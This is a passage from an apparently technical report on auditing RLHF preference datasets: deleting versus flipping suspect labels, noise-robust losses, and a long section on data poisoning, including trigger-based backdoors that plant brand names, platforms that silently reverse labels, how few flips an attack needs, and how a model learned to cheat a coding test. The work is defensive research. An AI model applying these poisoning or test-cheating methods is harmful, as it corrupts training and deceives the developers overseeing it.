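They also used the reward models to train language models and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the responses. All four of their variants clearly beat the standard method on harmful prompts, with smaller gains on helpful ones. But flipping labels can't explain all of the improvement, because one variant changed no labels. It only required the reward model to leave a wider gap between the scores of two responses when the ten models showed a clear difference between them.

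### Deletion against flipping for the same flags

Yeh and Li compared deleting flagged pairs with flipping their labels, using five ways of flagging pairs on four datasets. For each combination, they used DPO to train one copy of Llama-3-8B on each version of the data. A separate reward model then scored the trained models' responses.

Deletion gave a higher average score than flipping in 16 of the 20 comparisons. It beat leaving the data uncleaned in 13, while flipping did so in only three.

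The exceptions mostly fit the rule. When all six models on a committee had to reject a label, flipping did better than deletion on Anthropic-HH (6.84 compared with 6.28) and HelpSteer2 (5.37 compared with 5.21). When a simple majority was enough, which should make the flags less precise, deletion did better than flipping on all four datasets. But on HelpSteer2, flipping and deleting the unanimously rejected labels both did worse than leaving the data alone (6.51).

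If the prompt is useless or both responses are bad, flipping the label keeps a bad pair in the dataset, another disadvantage the rule does not account for. Yeh and Li also trained each model to imitate the preferred responses before applying DPO, so every flip changed which response the model imitated.

Label quality does not easily explain some of the scores. On PKU-SafeRLHF, deleting the pairs that the whole committee rejected cut the average score from 6.32 to 3.27, but deleting all the pairs that a majority rejected, including those same pairs, raised it from 6.32 to 8.48. This swing suggests that the results vary a lot for other reasons. For two of the five flagging methods, the published score is also the best of four cut-offs, which makes those methods look better than they would in practice. Because a reward model did the scoring, the comparison may also favour cleaning methods that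 rely on reward models.

### Four versions of Anthropic-HH

Song and colleagues tested a wider set of treatments on the 8,500 pairs they had flagged by comparing each pair's label with the labels of similar pairs. They used DPO to train a 9-billion-parameter language model on each of four versions of the dataset, with the same number of steps each time. The accuracy in the table is the share of 8,535 test pairs for which the trained model's ranking matches the label.

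| Training set | Pairs deleted | Labels flipped | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | 0 | 0 | 68.45% |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 3,830 | 0 | 68.76% |
| All flagged pairs deleted | 8,344 | 0 | 68.79% |
| Confirmed inversions flipped | 974 | 2,890 | 68.96% |

An inversion is a case where the LLM arbitrator compared two labels and found only one of them wrong. Where it found both wrong, the last version of the dataset excludes both pairs. The confirmed errors include some neighbours that the original check did not flag.

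The best result is only 0.51 points above the uncleaned one, a difference of about 44 test pairs. Each figure in the table comes from a single training run, and a second run on the flipped dataset reached 68.55%. That run used an earlier version of the training software, as did the run with confirmed errors deleted (68.76%). Flipping therefore scored higher than the alternatives with one version and lower than deletion with the other. The model scored 68.54% before any DPO training, so a full pass over the uncleaned data didn't improve its accuracy on these labels.

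To separate the effect of cleaning from chance, Song and colleagues took one model after 1,000 training steps and trained it for another 254 steps, five times on the uncleaned data and five times on the flipped version. They measured accuracy against test labels that were also corrected using the arbitrator's verdicts.

| Test pairs | Uncleaned | Inversions flipped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
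| 142 pairs whose labels the arbitrator reversed | 68.3% | 71.9% | 3.6 points |
| All 8,486 pairs | 69.35% | 69.50% | 0.15 points |

On the 142 reversed pairs, every run trained on the flipped data beat every run trained on the uncleaned data (p = 0.008), but the difference was about five pairs. The model may also have just learned the arbitrator's preferences, since the same arbitrator decided which training labels to flip and which test labels to reverse.

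### Why deleting sound pairs did no harm

Deleting every flagged pair, which required no arbitrator, did about as well as deleting only the errors the arbitrator confirmed, even though the arbitrator had cleared 4,969 of the flagged pairs, nearly 60%.

The decision rule partly explains this. The arbitrator found 32.4% of the flagged labels wrong, compared with 14.9% of random ones. With p at 14.9%, the rule is to delete pairs whose labels are more than 32.45% likely to be wrong, so the flagged group was almost exactly at the break-even point. Any ties among the cleared pairs would favour deletion.

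The arbitrator had instructions to report an error only when a label was objectively wrong, and to pass a pair if the choice was a toss-up or both responses were poor. The labels it cleared therefore probably included many that were not useful.

The training run on the uncleaned data supports this explanation. The model learned from the cleared pairs, but less than from ordinary pairs. By step 1,200, it ranked 64% of the cleared pairs in the labelled order, compared with 71% of a clean sample and 36% of the confirmed errors. Song and colleagues also compared pairs' gradients with the direction in which the model moved over the next 500 steps. The gradient opposed that direction for 37% of clean pairs, 45% of cleared pairs and 57% of confirmed errors.

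Deleting all the flagged pairs raised accuracy by 0.34 points, but this improvement could be due to chance, because the two runs on the flipped dataset differed by more than that.

### Retraining after influence-based cleaning

The influence scores described earlier have been better at finding bad labels than at improving the models trained afterwards. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025), Fein and Aranguiz-Dias used them to delete pairs from TL;DR, a dataset of human choices between two summaries of the same text. To save computation, they kept about 8,500 pairs with short summaries and left out the original texts. Their 1-billion-parameter reward model could therefore learn about the summaries' style but hardly about their accuracy.

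Deleting the 10% of pairs with the most harmful influence scores, about 850, raised test accuracy by 1.5%. This was the best result at any cut-off, but with 1,000 test pairs it was not statistically significant. At that cut-off, deleting by influence score did better than deleting at random or by a simpler comparison of gradients.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias also deleted the pairs that seemed most helpful, which had a much larger effect. Removing the top 30% reduced the reward model's accuracy to chance when pairs were ranked by gradient similarity, and to about 56% when they were ranked by influence score. Deleting pairs using a bad ranking can therefore lower accuracy by more than using a good ranking can raise it.

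Min and colleagues flipped the labels with the most harmful scores, instead of deleting those pairs, in the training sets where they had planted errors. They then retrained the reward model and measured its accuracy on validation pairs that contradicted the planted bias and on pairs that agreed with it.

| Labels flipped | Accuracy, shorter response preferred | Accuracy, longer response preferred |
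|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 44.9% |
| 3.28% | 54.5% | 42.8% |
| 6.56% | 59.4% | 40.8% |
| 9.84% | 64.1% | 38.1% |
| None, before planting errors | 58.5% | 41.8% |

Min and colleagues flipped 9.84% of the labels, one and a half times the number of errors they had planted, and got higher accuracy on short responses than with the original dataset. They suggest that the extra flips corrected biased labels that were already there. However, accuracy on longer responses fell below its original level, so the flips may instead have introduced a bias towards short answers. Influence scores had an average precision of only 0.24 for the planted errors, so most of the flipped labels were probably not planted errors.

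The pairs in which the shorter response was preferred also served as the validation set for the influence scores. Accuracy on them should rise, because the scores were designed to find changes that would raise it. Accuracy across both groups of pairs rose from 47.1% to 49.3%, compared with 49.0% for the original dataset. All three figures are below 50%, which is odd for trained reward models and makes the experiment a poor guide to overall quality.

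The sycophancy results are more encouraging. Flipping 6.26% of labels raised overall accuracy from 64% to 70%, though on only 321 pairs. Accuracy rose from 55.6% to 71.9% on pairs where the less sycophantic response was preferred, and fell from 74% to 68% on the others.

Deletion also helped in two experiments described earlier, each with a narrow target. Xiao and Aranguri halved the rate of one kind of harmful response, and Shi and colleagues raised accuracy on a safety test by up to two points. Cleaning seems to help most when the auditor knows which fault to look for and measures it afterwards.

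### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

A developer who can't afford verdicts can leave the labels alone and change the loss. Write L for the ordinary loss on the recorded label and L′ for the loss if the label were reversed, and suppose that a share ε of labels is wrong. Label smoothing trains on a mixture of the two:

(1 − ε)L + εL′.

This stops the model from becoming extremely confident about any one pair, but it also shrinks the score gaps that wrong labels have already shrunk. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead:

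[(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε).

If the recorded label is right with probability 1 − ε, the terms for the reversed label cancel on average, leaving exactly the loss the correct label would have given. One example is a large group of similar pairs in which 80% of careful people prefer response y and 13% of labels are then reversed at random.

| Labels and loss | Score gap the model learns |
|---|---|
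| Labels without errors, ordinary loss | 1.39 |
| Labels with errors, ordinary loss | 0.95 |
| Labels with errors, label smoothing | 0.68 |
| Labels with errors, robust DPO | 1.39 |

The correction amplifies noise along with the signal. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the upper bound on the trained model's error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the share of wrong labels. This factor is 1.35 when 13% of labels are wrong. Because the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs, matching the bound for error-free labels takes about 1.8 times as much data at that error rate, and four times as much at 25%.

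Their proof assumes that every label has the same chance of being reversed, that this chance is below one half, and that the developer knows it. They suggest choosing ε in practice by cross-validation, trying several values and comparing the results on held-out data. If the developer sets ε to 13% when the labels contain no errors, the gap in the example grows from 1.39 to 2.26, and the model becomes more certain than people are.

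A shared bias violates the assumption more seriously. Suppose 60% of the labels on some type of pair favour a padded answer over a better short one. The ordinary loss gives the padded answer a lead of 0.41 points. Robust DPO with ε at 13% increases the lead to 0.55, because it treats the majority as right and the minority as noise. Label smoothing instead reduces the lead from 0.41 to 0.30.

In experiments on film reviews and Anthropic-HH, Chowdhury and colleagues found that robust DPO performed better with noisy labels than ordinary DPO or label smoothing did. They had added the noise themselves, so these results are weak evidence of how the method would perform with biased annotators.

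*ROPO* (2024) alternates between training and filtering. During training, the loss reduces the gradients of pairs about which the model is very uncertain, so that the model doesn't fit doubtful labels. During filtering, it discards the pairs with the largest losses. It then uses rejection sampling, which generates candidate responses and keeps only the suitable ones, to recover useful information from the discarded prompts.

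The filter works only if wrong labels have larger losses than correct ones. That is plausible when mistakes are scattered, but not when annotators share a bias. In the two-parameter example from the discussion of influence scores, a loss-based filter would have kept the labels that favoured padding and discarded the correct labels that contradicted them.

Smoothing can also be limited to suspicious pairs. Wang and colleagues smoothed only the pairs with negative margins, and the resulting reward models were more stable than those trained with the ordinary loss. But unlike giving a pair no weight, smoothing its label to 50% teaches the model that the two responses are equally good. That is right for a tie but wrong for a pair with a clear winner that the auditor hasn't identified, and 85 of the hundred flagged pairs had a clear winner.

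### What deletion removes besides errors

The decision rule compares a flagged pair with other pairs that teach the model the same thing, but a rare topic may have no such pairs. A label that is 40% likely to be wrong is worth deleting when thousands of better labels cover the same topic, but if it is the only label on its topic, keeping it teaches the model more than deleting it.

Song and colleagues protect rare prompts with what they call a one-of-a-kind score:

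1 − (number of pairs that count this one as a neighbour) / 15.

Each pair has 15 neighbours, so a typical pair appears on about 15 other pairs' lists and scores near zero. A pair that appears on no list scores 1. They exempt from deletion any pair that scores above 0.9, meaning it appears on at most one list. An isolated prompt needs this protection because its nearest neighbours may be about something else, so an apparent contradiction may reflect the difference in topic.

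The exemption covered 2,409 pairs (1.5% of the dataset) and kept only 39 confirmed errors in training. It didn't prevent flipping, since a flipped pair still covers its topic. Song and colleagues did not train a model without the exemption, so how much the exemption helps is unknown.

This safeguard doesn't protect minority views on common topics. A question about abortion or immigration may have hundreds of neighbours, and any check based on agreement will tend to flag a sincere label that goes against most of them as an error. If 30% of people prefer response z to response y, training on everyone's labels gives y a lead of 0.85 points. Deleting half of the minority's labels increases the lead to 1.54, and flipping them instead increases it to 1.73. The model then treats a contested question as nearly settled. An expert can't settle such pairs either, so it is safest to leave them in the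 dataset with their original labels and to compare the balance of labels on contested topics before and after cleaning.

Deleting all of one annotator's labels can cause both kinds of loss. The same rule applies to the annotator's error rate. If 13% of other labels are wrong, the rule would keep the labels of someone who errs on 25% of pairs, delete those of someone who answers at random, and flip those of someone who is always wrong. But an honest annotator who disagrees with the majority on 30% of pairs would appear to be wrong on 35%, and the rule would delete all of that person's labels too.

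Deleting one annotator's work can also lose a lot of data. The roughly 20 workers who produced most of Anthropic-HH averaged about 6,400 pairs each and chose their own topics, so deleting one worker's pairs could remove most of the data on that person's favourite subjects. Before deleting an annotator's work, the auditor should check which topics nobody else covered and have those pairs relabelled.

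## How the checks fare against deliberate poisoning

Careless annotators scatter their errors, so correct labels on similar pairs counteract them. A saboteur can choose which pairs to mislabel, an attack that security researchers call data poisoning. In the version considered here, some annotators choose labels to steer the model, but the developer still supplies all the prompts and responses.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, describe several ways an attacker could tamper with preference labels. He could sign up on an online marketplace, get hired through a labelling firm, bribe existing annotators, or infect their devices with malware that submits answers for them. Each takes money or effort, so they assume he can flip only a limited number of labels. His goal is to raise or lower the reward model's score for a response of his choice.

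### Attacks that change more than labels

An attacker who can also edit the text has much more power. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) altered 3% of the pairs in Anthropic-HH. They inserted a chosen name, such as a company's, into the preferred response and added a short trigger sentence to the prompt. Models trained on this data then mentioned the name more often when the trigger appeared. Averaged over four names, the increase ranged from under 1 to 82 percentage points, and larger models were not inherently safer. A developer who keeps its own copy of the prompts and responses can detect such edits by comparing that copy with the dataset, but this does not check the labels.

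A compromised annotation platform could change anyone's answers before they reach the developer. Statistics on individual annotators would then be of little use, because the bad labels would appear under honest people's names.

The software that trains the model is another weak point. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, simulated a training platform that detects pairs about hate speech and reverses their labels. When it reversed the labels of every pair it detected, one reward model's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 59.1% and another's from 66.7% to 63.4%. A developer could easily blame such small drops on ordinary variation. Auditing the stored dataset wouldn't reveal the attack, because the platform changes the labels afterwards. The developer would have to compare the labels used in training with the audited copy.

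### How many flips an attack needs

Wu and colleagues flipped 0.3% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a safety dataset in which annotators had marked the less harmful of two responses. They changed about 90 of 30,000 pairs, then trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters. They reported a 100% success rate both at promoting a response that a model trained on the original labels had scored very low and at demoting one it had scored very high. Accuracy on test pairs hardly changed.

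They attribute this to repetition in the dataset. Its prompts and responses are fairly limited, so many pairs contain something identical or very similar to the target, and flipping a few of their labels changes the target's score substantially. Their other datasets were harder to poison. With Amazon product ratings, flipping 1% of labels gave a success rate of 60–70%, and reaching 100% required flipping 5%. On two of three simulated robot tasks, flipping even 10% gave a success rate of just over 50%.

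The 0.3% result comes from a single run, whereas the other experiments used five. It concerns the reward model's score for one response, and nobody used that reward model to train a language model and see if the language model's behaviour changed. The attacker could also choose which labels to flip from the whole dataset, but a real annotator can flip only the labels he is asked to provide.

Changing a model's general behaviour takes many more flips. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tried to make language models harmful across a wide range of topics, using 42,537 pairs from the harmlessness half of Anthropic-HH. Poisoning 0.5% of the pairs was enough only when they also added a trigger to the prompts. With flips alone, they had to flip as much as 25% of the labels, even after choosing pairs for their effect on training. They call this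 impractical in a real-world setting.

Kusaka and colleagues had the more modest goal of making a model's answers longer. Flipping 5% of the labels in Anthropic-HH lengthened the average response by 55% to 163%, depending on the model. They then found a smaller set of flips with a similar purpose, which reduced the share of labels flipped to about 3.5% for two of the three models. Responses were still longer than normal, but by less.

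The number of flips determines whether a random sample can reveal the attack. The last column below uses the earlier formula for 80% power, assuming that the auditor knows the honest error rate is 13% and that every flip reverses a correct label.

| Goal of the attack | Labels flipped | Expert verdicts needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Change the score of one response | 0.3% | 78,000 |
| Make responses longer, with fewer flips | 3.5% | 610 |
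| Make responses longer | 5% | 310 |
| Make the model harmful in general | 25% | 15 |

An ordinary audit can therefore detect an attack broad enough to change the model's general behaviour, but not a narrow one. In a set of 30,000 pairs, drawing without replacement reduces the number of verdicts needed from 78,000 to about 22,000, which is still nearly three-quarters of the data.

### Defences tested against poisoning

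Wu and colleagues tried four defences that other researchers had developed for ordinary classification or regression:

- *Spectral outlier removal* looks for data points that stand out from the rest in the model's internal representation and deletes them.
- *Meta-Sift* tries to identify a part of the training data that contains no poison.
- *Loss outlier removal* trains a model, deletes the pairs with the highest loss, and trains again.
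- *ALIBI* adds random noise to the labels and then corrects for it statistically, so that no single label has much effect.

| Defence | Robots, video games and product ratings | Safety dataset, 0.3% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral outlier removal | Little effect in most cases | No significant effect |
| Meta-Sift | Not consistently effective | Not tested, because it was too slow |
| Loss outlier removal | Comparable to ALIBI on video games, little effect elsewhere | No significant effect |
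| ALIBI | The best overall, but many attacks still succeeded | No effect |

ALIBI did best on the product ratings. With 10% of labels flipped, it reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to about 60% for promoting a target and about 40% for demoting one.

Removing high-loss pairs fails on the safety dataset, probably because honest mistakes far outnumber the attacker's flips. The filter deleted about 135 pairs, one and a half times as many as the attacker had flipped. If 13% of the labels were already wrong, the dataset would contain 3,900 honest mistakes and only 90 flips. Even if every deleted label were wrong, only about three would be the attacker's, unless the flips had unusually high losses. To find most of the flips, a filter would have to delete much more of the data.

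Pathmanathan and colleagues tested similar filters on data in which 5% of the pairs were poisoned. Spectral methods did not separate the poisoned pairs from the clean ones, even when the model had clearly learned the attack. Grouping pairs by their gradients produced a few groups made up mostly of poison, but each contained only one to five pairs. Deleting the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poison.

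Deleting pairs with the *lowest* loss did better, catching 60% of the poison in one of three attacks. If that filter also removed 10% of the data, its precision was 30% and its enrichment was 6. The model had probably learned the poisoned pairs so thoroughly that their loss was low. The filter missed most of the poison in the other two attacks, and an auditor wouldn't know in advance which attack to expect.

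These tests are weaker evidence about flips than about triggers, because at least the spectral test used prompts with a trigger. But both teams found that filters designed to spot unusual data did not work reliably on preference pairs.

### How far untrusted labels can move a reward model

An auditor can also ask how much damage a given number of untrusted labels could do, without trying to identify them. Kusaka and colleagues answer this for a reward model that multiplies a fixed list of features by trained weights. Let f_i be the difference in features between the two responses in pair i, a_i the share of annotations favouring the first response, and w the weights. Training reaches its minimum when

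Σ a_i f_i = Σ σ(w·f_i) f_i.

The labels appear only in the sum on the left, so any two sets of labels with the same sum produce the same reward model.

Suppose length is the only feature and all 1,000 labels in a dataset favour the shorter response. The responses differ by 500 words in 100 pairs and by 100 words in the other 900. Flipping 100 random labels reverses about 10 of the large differences and 90 of the small ones, which moves the sum by 10 × 500 + 90 × 100, or 14,000 words. Reversing 28 of the large differences moves it by the same amount. An auditor who assumed that 28 untrusted labels could do no more damage than 28 random flips would underestimate the damage by a factor of more than three.

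The general bound works in the same way. Write d for the part of a change in the labels that affects the reward model, leaving out any changes that cancel in the sum. To produce d, an attacker has to flip at least

k = Σ d_i² / max|d_i|

labels. The proof is short. Let c_i be any change in the labels that produces d. Then Σ d_i c_i equals Σ d_i², because the parts of c that cancel contribute nothing. But Σ d_i c_i can't exceed max|d_i| times Σ|c_i|, and Σ|c_i| is the number of flips. In the example the bound is exactly 28. If k labels come from people the developer doesn't trust, it should be prepared for any change in the reward model whose bound is k or less.

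This explains why a large dataset with few model features is more vulnerable. Labels affect a model with 4,000 features through only 4,000 numbers, whether there are 5,000 labels or 500,000. With more labels per feature, more sets of label flips produce the same reward model, and the smallest set may be much smaller than the most obvious one. In Kusaka and colleagues' simulations, an attacker could use fewer flips once there were about five times as many pairs as features. On real data, the reduction was 20% to 30% with the 160,800 pairs of Anthropic-HH and 8% to 13% with 73,907 pairs from another dataset. They found no reduction in a dataset with fewer training pairs than features.

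Having more features protects less when training changes the features, as it usually does in a language model. In the worst case, an attack then needs fewer flips than the bound for fixed features. Kusaka and colleagues consider this worst case too pessimistic, because real training probably wouldn't reach the exact solution the attacker needs.

In the simulations, collecting several annotations per pair did not much change the share of annotations an attacker had to flip. But with three annotations per pair instead of one, the same share means about three times as many flipped answers. The simulations also trained the model on every annotation and did not test majority voting. If the developer instead takes the majority of three annotations, one dishonest vote decides the label only when the two honest annotators disagree, which happens on 23% of pairs at an error rate of 13%.

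### Guarantees against a limited attacker

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, derive conditions under which no attack with a given number of label flips can succeed. They study DPO on a fixed dataset, again with trained weights on fixed features. Here, flipping a label changes the loss gradient by an amount that doesn't depend on the current weights. To make training stop at the attacker's target, these changes must together cancel g, the clean data's gradient at that target.

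No feature vector in their model is longer than 1, so the difference between two of them is at most 2 and one flip can move the gradient by at most 2β. The attacker therefore needs at least

‖g‖ / (2β)

flips, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. This doesn't mean that a developer can gain safety by lowering β, because g depends on β as well. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments with triggers, a lower β made models easier to poison.

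The bound improves if the flips push in different directions. Let B be the largest change that one flip can cause, and let μ measure how closely the two most similar changes line up, from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for the same or opposite ones. No attack with K flips can reach the target exactly if

‖g‖² > B²[K + μK(K − 1)].

For example, let the gradient have length 10 and let one flip move it by at most 1.

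| Similarity of the two closest changes (μ) | Largest attack that the condition rules out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 flips |
| 0.1 | 27 flips |
| 0 | 99 flips |

The guarantee is weakest for repetitive data, which fits the explanation for the success at 0.3%. Even one duplicate raises μ to 1, because μ depends on the two most similar pairs. Removing duplicates would strengthen the guarantee but might barely change the real risk.

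An auditor also has to specify a target to calculate g, so the guarantee covers only the outcomes the auditor has thought of. Yang and colleagues tested their theory on small subsets of real preference data, with 7 flips among 50 pairs and 10 among 401. They planted attacks they knew to be possible, so the experiments don't show how few flips would be enough in a full dataset.

A stronger defence exists for online RLHF, in which the model keeps collecting feedback as it learns. In *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, Yang, Lyu and colleagues raise the algorithm's reward estimates by an amount that depends on how many answers an attacker could change, so the algorithm keeps trying options that false feedback has made look bad. They prove that it withstands any attacker who changes no more answers than a known limit. An auditor with a fixed dataset cannot use this method directly, because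 it relies on collecting more feedback. Noise-tolerant losses such as robust DPO do work on fixed data, but their guarantee assumes that errors are random.

### Concentrated and dispersed flips

None of these poisoning experiments tested peer comparison, gold questions, influence scores or comparisons with neighbouring pairs, so what follows is mostly calculation or inference. It assumes the same 90 flips among 30,000 labels, with 100 annotators who each supply 300 labels and an honest error rate of 13%. As in the earlier calculations, one account that makes all the flips has an error rate of 43%, while ten accounts that share them have an error rate of 16% each.

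| Check on each account | Flags an honest account | Flags the account with all 90 flips | Flags each of ten accounts with 9 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 expert verdicts | under 0.1% | 80% | 0.2% |
| 50 comparisons with peers | 1% | 87% | 3% |
| 20 gold questions | 3.7% | 92% | 9% |

All three checks usually catch a saboteur who uses one account, but they usually miss any given account if he uses ten. There is about a 60% chance that at least one of the ten fails the gold questions, but three or four honest annotators will probably fail them too.

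The figures for gold questions also assume that the saboteur flips gold questions as often as ordinary pairs. They don't apply if he targets a topic that no gold question covers, such as a contested topic.

**Random samples.** Grouping a random sample by topic makes a narrow attack much easier to detect, because the flips have to concentrate on pairs related to its target. If all 90 flips fall on a topic with 300 pairs, the error rate there rises to 43%, and 35 expert verdicts on that topic have an 80% chance of revealing the problem. Spreading the flips over more accounts doesn't help the saboteur evade this check. But the auditor has to define the topics narrowly enough. If the same flips fall on a topic with 1,500 pairs, the error rate rises only to 19%, and detecting the rise takes about 220 verdicts.

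**Comparisons between annotators.** Peer comparison also becomes more robust if the auditor collects 50 second labels on each topic instead of comparing accounts. The earlier alarm at 19 disagreements then has the same 87% chance of going off on the poisoned topic with 300 pairs, provided that the second labels come from honest people. Checking 100 topics this way would take 5,000 crowd answers. Raising the alarm would require no expert verdicts, but topics on which people sincerely disagree would also trigger it, so an expert would still have to read some of the pairs.

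Influence scores don't depend on who supplied a label, so spreading flips across accounts should make no difference. The closest measurements are Min and colleagues' detection results for planted biases, but those flips followed a general rule and the validation pairs were chosen to expose it. An attack on one response would probably go unnoticed unless the validation set included something similar to that response. Repetition could also hide the flips, because each of many near-identical labels may have little effect alone.

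Comparing each label with those of similar pairs should expose a few flips among many such pairs, since they contradict the labels around them. The check can fail when a saboteur controls most of the labels in a small group. If 13 of 100 nearly identical pairs are already mislabelled, flipping 38 correct labels makes 51 wrong, and the remaining correct labels start to look like the errors. A budget of 90 flips is enough to do this to two such groups. If the auditor then automatically flips any label that disagrees with its neighbours, the remaining correct labels will become wrong too. An expert who reads the pairs isn't misled in this way, which is a good reason to require a fresh judgement before changing any label.

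### Limiting one annotator's share of a topic

Most of these checks are meant to detect damage after it has happened. A developer can also limit the damage in advance by capping how many labels any one person supplies on a topic. The bound from Kusaka and colleagues supports this, since a saboteur who supplies fewer labels can change the reward model less. The experiments above did not test caps, so the case for them is purely mathematical.

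Suppose honest annotators err on 13% of the pairs on a topic, the reward model cannot distinguish those pairs from one another, and one annotator always gives the wrong answer.

| Saboteur's share of the topic's labels | Share of labels that are wrong | Gap between good and bad responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13% | 1.9 points |
| 5% | 17% | 1.6 points |
| 10% | 22% | 1.3 points |
| 20% | 30% | 0.8 points |
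| 43% | 50% | none |

In general, the gap disappears when the saboteur's share reaches

(1 − 2e) / (2 − 2e),

where e is the honest error rate. With e at 25%, a third of the labels is enough. A cap of 5% leaves most of the gap intact, and on a topic with 300 pairs it limits each account to 15 labels. A saboteur who needed 90 flips there would have to control at least six accounts.

A cap on each annotator's share of the whole dataset does not prevent one person from dominating a single topic. Someone who supplies only 1% of 30,000 labels could supply every label on a topic with 300 pairs. This is a realistic concern when annotators choose their own subjects, as the workers who produced Anthropic-HH did. Assigning pairs at random largely prevents this. An annotator with 1% of the work would receive about three of the topic's 300 pairs, with less than a 1% chance of receiving more than eight.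 Where annotators have to write their own prompts, the developer could ask other people to choose between the responses.

The cap should also apply to groups of nearly identical pairs, since 38 labels were enough to take over a group of 100. Removing duplicates before labelling would make such groups rarer.

For an existing dataset, the auditor can count each annotator's labels by topic if the records identify annotators. Someone with 60 of the 300 labels on a topic is 45 over a 5% cap. Other annotators can relabel a random 45 of those 60 pairs. If the auditor can't afford that, giving each of the 60 labels a weight of 0.21 reduces the annotator's share of the total weight to 5%. Relabelling is better if the annotator is honest, because down-weighting discards most of what the model could learn from their labels.

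Caps apply to accounts, so they work only if opening a new account is difficult. An attacker with ten accounts, each at the 5% limit, could still supply half the labels on a topic. Checking identities and delaying access to sensitive topics would make this harder. Strict caps also cause problems on topics that few people can judge, such as medical questions in a less common language. With only four qualified annotators, at least one must supply a quarter of the labels or more. The developer would do better to let them exceed the cap and to have an outside expert check a random sample of each person's work.

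## Dividing a fixed verification budget

An auditor who can afford 2,000 expert verdicts could spend the money on random labels, the top of a ranked list, gold questions or second opinions. These checks find some of the same errors. The best split depends on what is wrong with the dataset, and the auditor has to spend some of the budget to learn that.

### The allocation problem

Let x_k be the amount of check k that the auditor buys, such as a number of expert verdicts or crowd answers. Let c_k be the cost of one unit and H_k(x_k) the harm that the check should remove on average. With a budget B, the auditor wants to

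maximise H₁(x₁) + H₂(x₂) + … subject to c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … ≤ B.

If the last unit of money spent on one check removes less harm than it would remove elsewhere, moving it improves the plan. At the best split no such move remains, so every check in use satisfies

H_k′(x_k) / c_k = λ,

where H_k′ is the harm that the next unit of check k removes and λ is the same for all of them. A check whose first unit removes less than λ per unit of cost gets no money.

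When auditing single labels, if label i is wrong with probability q_i and does harm h_i when wrong, judging it removes q_i h_i of harm on average. The auditor should therefore judge labels in descending order of q_i h_i / c_i.

Suppose the auditor has two ranked lists that don't overlap, and all errors do equal harm. Precision on the first list starts at 47% and falls by 8.5 points per 1,000 labels. On the second it starts at 40% and falls by 10 points per 1,000. Spending all 2,000 verdicts on the first list corrects 770 labels. The best split is 1,459 verdicts on the first list and 541 on the second, which corrects 797 labels. At that split, precision on both lists has fallen to 34.6%.

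Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, apply the same ordering to a related problem. They trained a language model on programming tasks using a test it could learn to cheat, with a budget to run a reliable test on only a third of the answers that passed. The model gave 16 answers per task, and training rewarded each answer for beating the others, so a cheating answer had the most influence when few others passed. Checking the groups of answers with few passes first brought cheating close to zero within about ten training steps. Checking groups in random order left it at 36% to 52% late in training and used about twice as many checks. Another rule did better on their formula for harm but trained a worse model, so such estimates are too rough for fine distinctions between rules.

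The rule of equal returns assumes that each check has diminishing returns and that the checks don't affect one another. Gold questions break the first assumption, since two per annotator let a quarter of random answerers through, while 20 catch 98% of them. Screening breaks the second because it removes errors that checking a ranked list might have found. The auditor therefore has to compare whole plans, not only the next unit of each check.

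Some checks use almost none of the budget and should come before the others. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) have a language model record attributes of each prompt and response, and fixed rules derive the label from those attributes. An auditor can recompute every label from these records without paying for a new judgement, but this does not check whether the attributes are right. The model failed to produce usable attributes for eight of 200 prompts that people had rated, and all eight were harmful prompts about self-harm.

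### Why precision falls down a ranked list

Let p be the share of wrong labels in the dataset. Let L be how many times more common a given score is among wrong labels than among right ones. The probability that a label with that score is wrong is

pL / (pL + 1 − p).

At an error rate of 13%, a precision of 47% requires an L of about 5.9. A useful ranking puts the scores with the highest L first, so precision falls as the auditor works down the list. It eventually falls below 13%, because the whole list averages 13%.

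The 47% precision of influence scores was measured on the top 100 labels in a set of 15,000, or the top 0.7%. In a set of 100,000, the same share is 667 labels, so 2,000 verdicts would reach three times as far down the ranking. Nobody has measured precision at that depth, so 940 wrong labels found (47% of 2,000) is an upper limit.

The auditor should stop when the latest batch is no longer a better use of the money than the next-best option. One batch of 100 labels is too small to judge this, because its precision has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. Averaging the last three batches reduces the margin to less than 6 points.

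### Checks that have to stay random

Some verdicts should still go to labels chosen at random, to estimate the error rate and to provide a control group for the ranking. With 300 such verdicts and an error rate of 13%, the margin of error is ±3.8 percentage points.

If 800 verdicts on ranked items find errors 47% of the time and 300 on random items find them 13% of the time, the enrichment is 3.6, with a 95% interval from about 2.7 to 4.9. The errors in the random sample also show what the ranking misses. If most of those errors are invented facts and the ranked list contains only long answers, the auditor needs another validation set more than another 100 labels from the same list.

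The remaining reason is that a saboteur may know the method. If the auditor reads only the highest-scoring labels, a saboteur who can estimate the scores will flip low-scoring ones, and the auditor won't find them unless the ranked budget is large enough to reach them.

Random inspection can give some topics a higher chance of being inspected than others. In an example with two topics, an undetected attack would do 4 units of harm on topic A and 2 on topic B. The auditor can inspect only one topic, and an inspection catches an attack 80% of the time.

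| Auditor's plan | Expected harm if he attacks A | Expected harm if he attacks B |
|---|---|---|
| Always inspect A | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| Inspect each half the time | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Inspect A 75% of the time and B 25% | 1.6 | 1.6 |

A saboteur who knows the plan picks the column that is worse for the auditor, so the last plan is the best of the three. That plan works even if he knows the probabilities, as long as he doesn't know which topic the auditor will draw. With more topics, the auditor sets the probabilities so that an attack has the same expected harm on every topic that might be inspected, and never inspects topics where an attack could do less harm than that.

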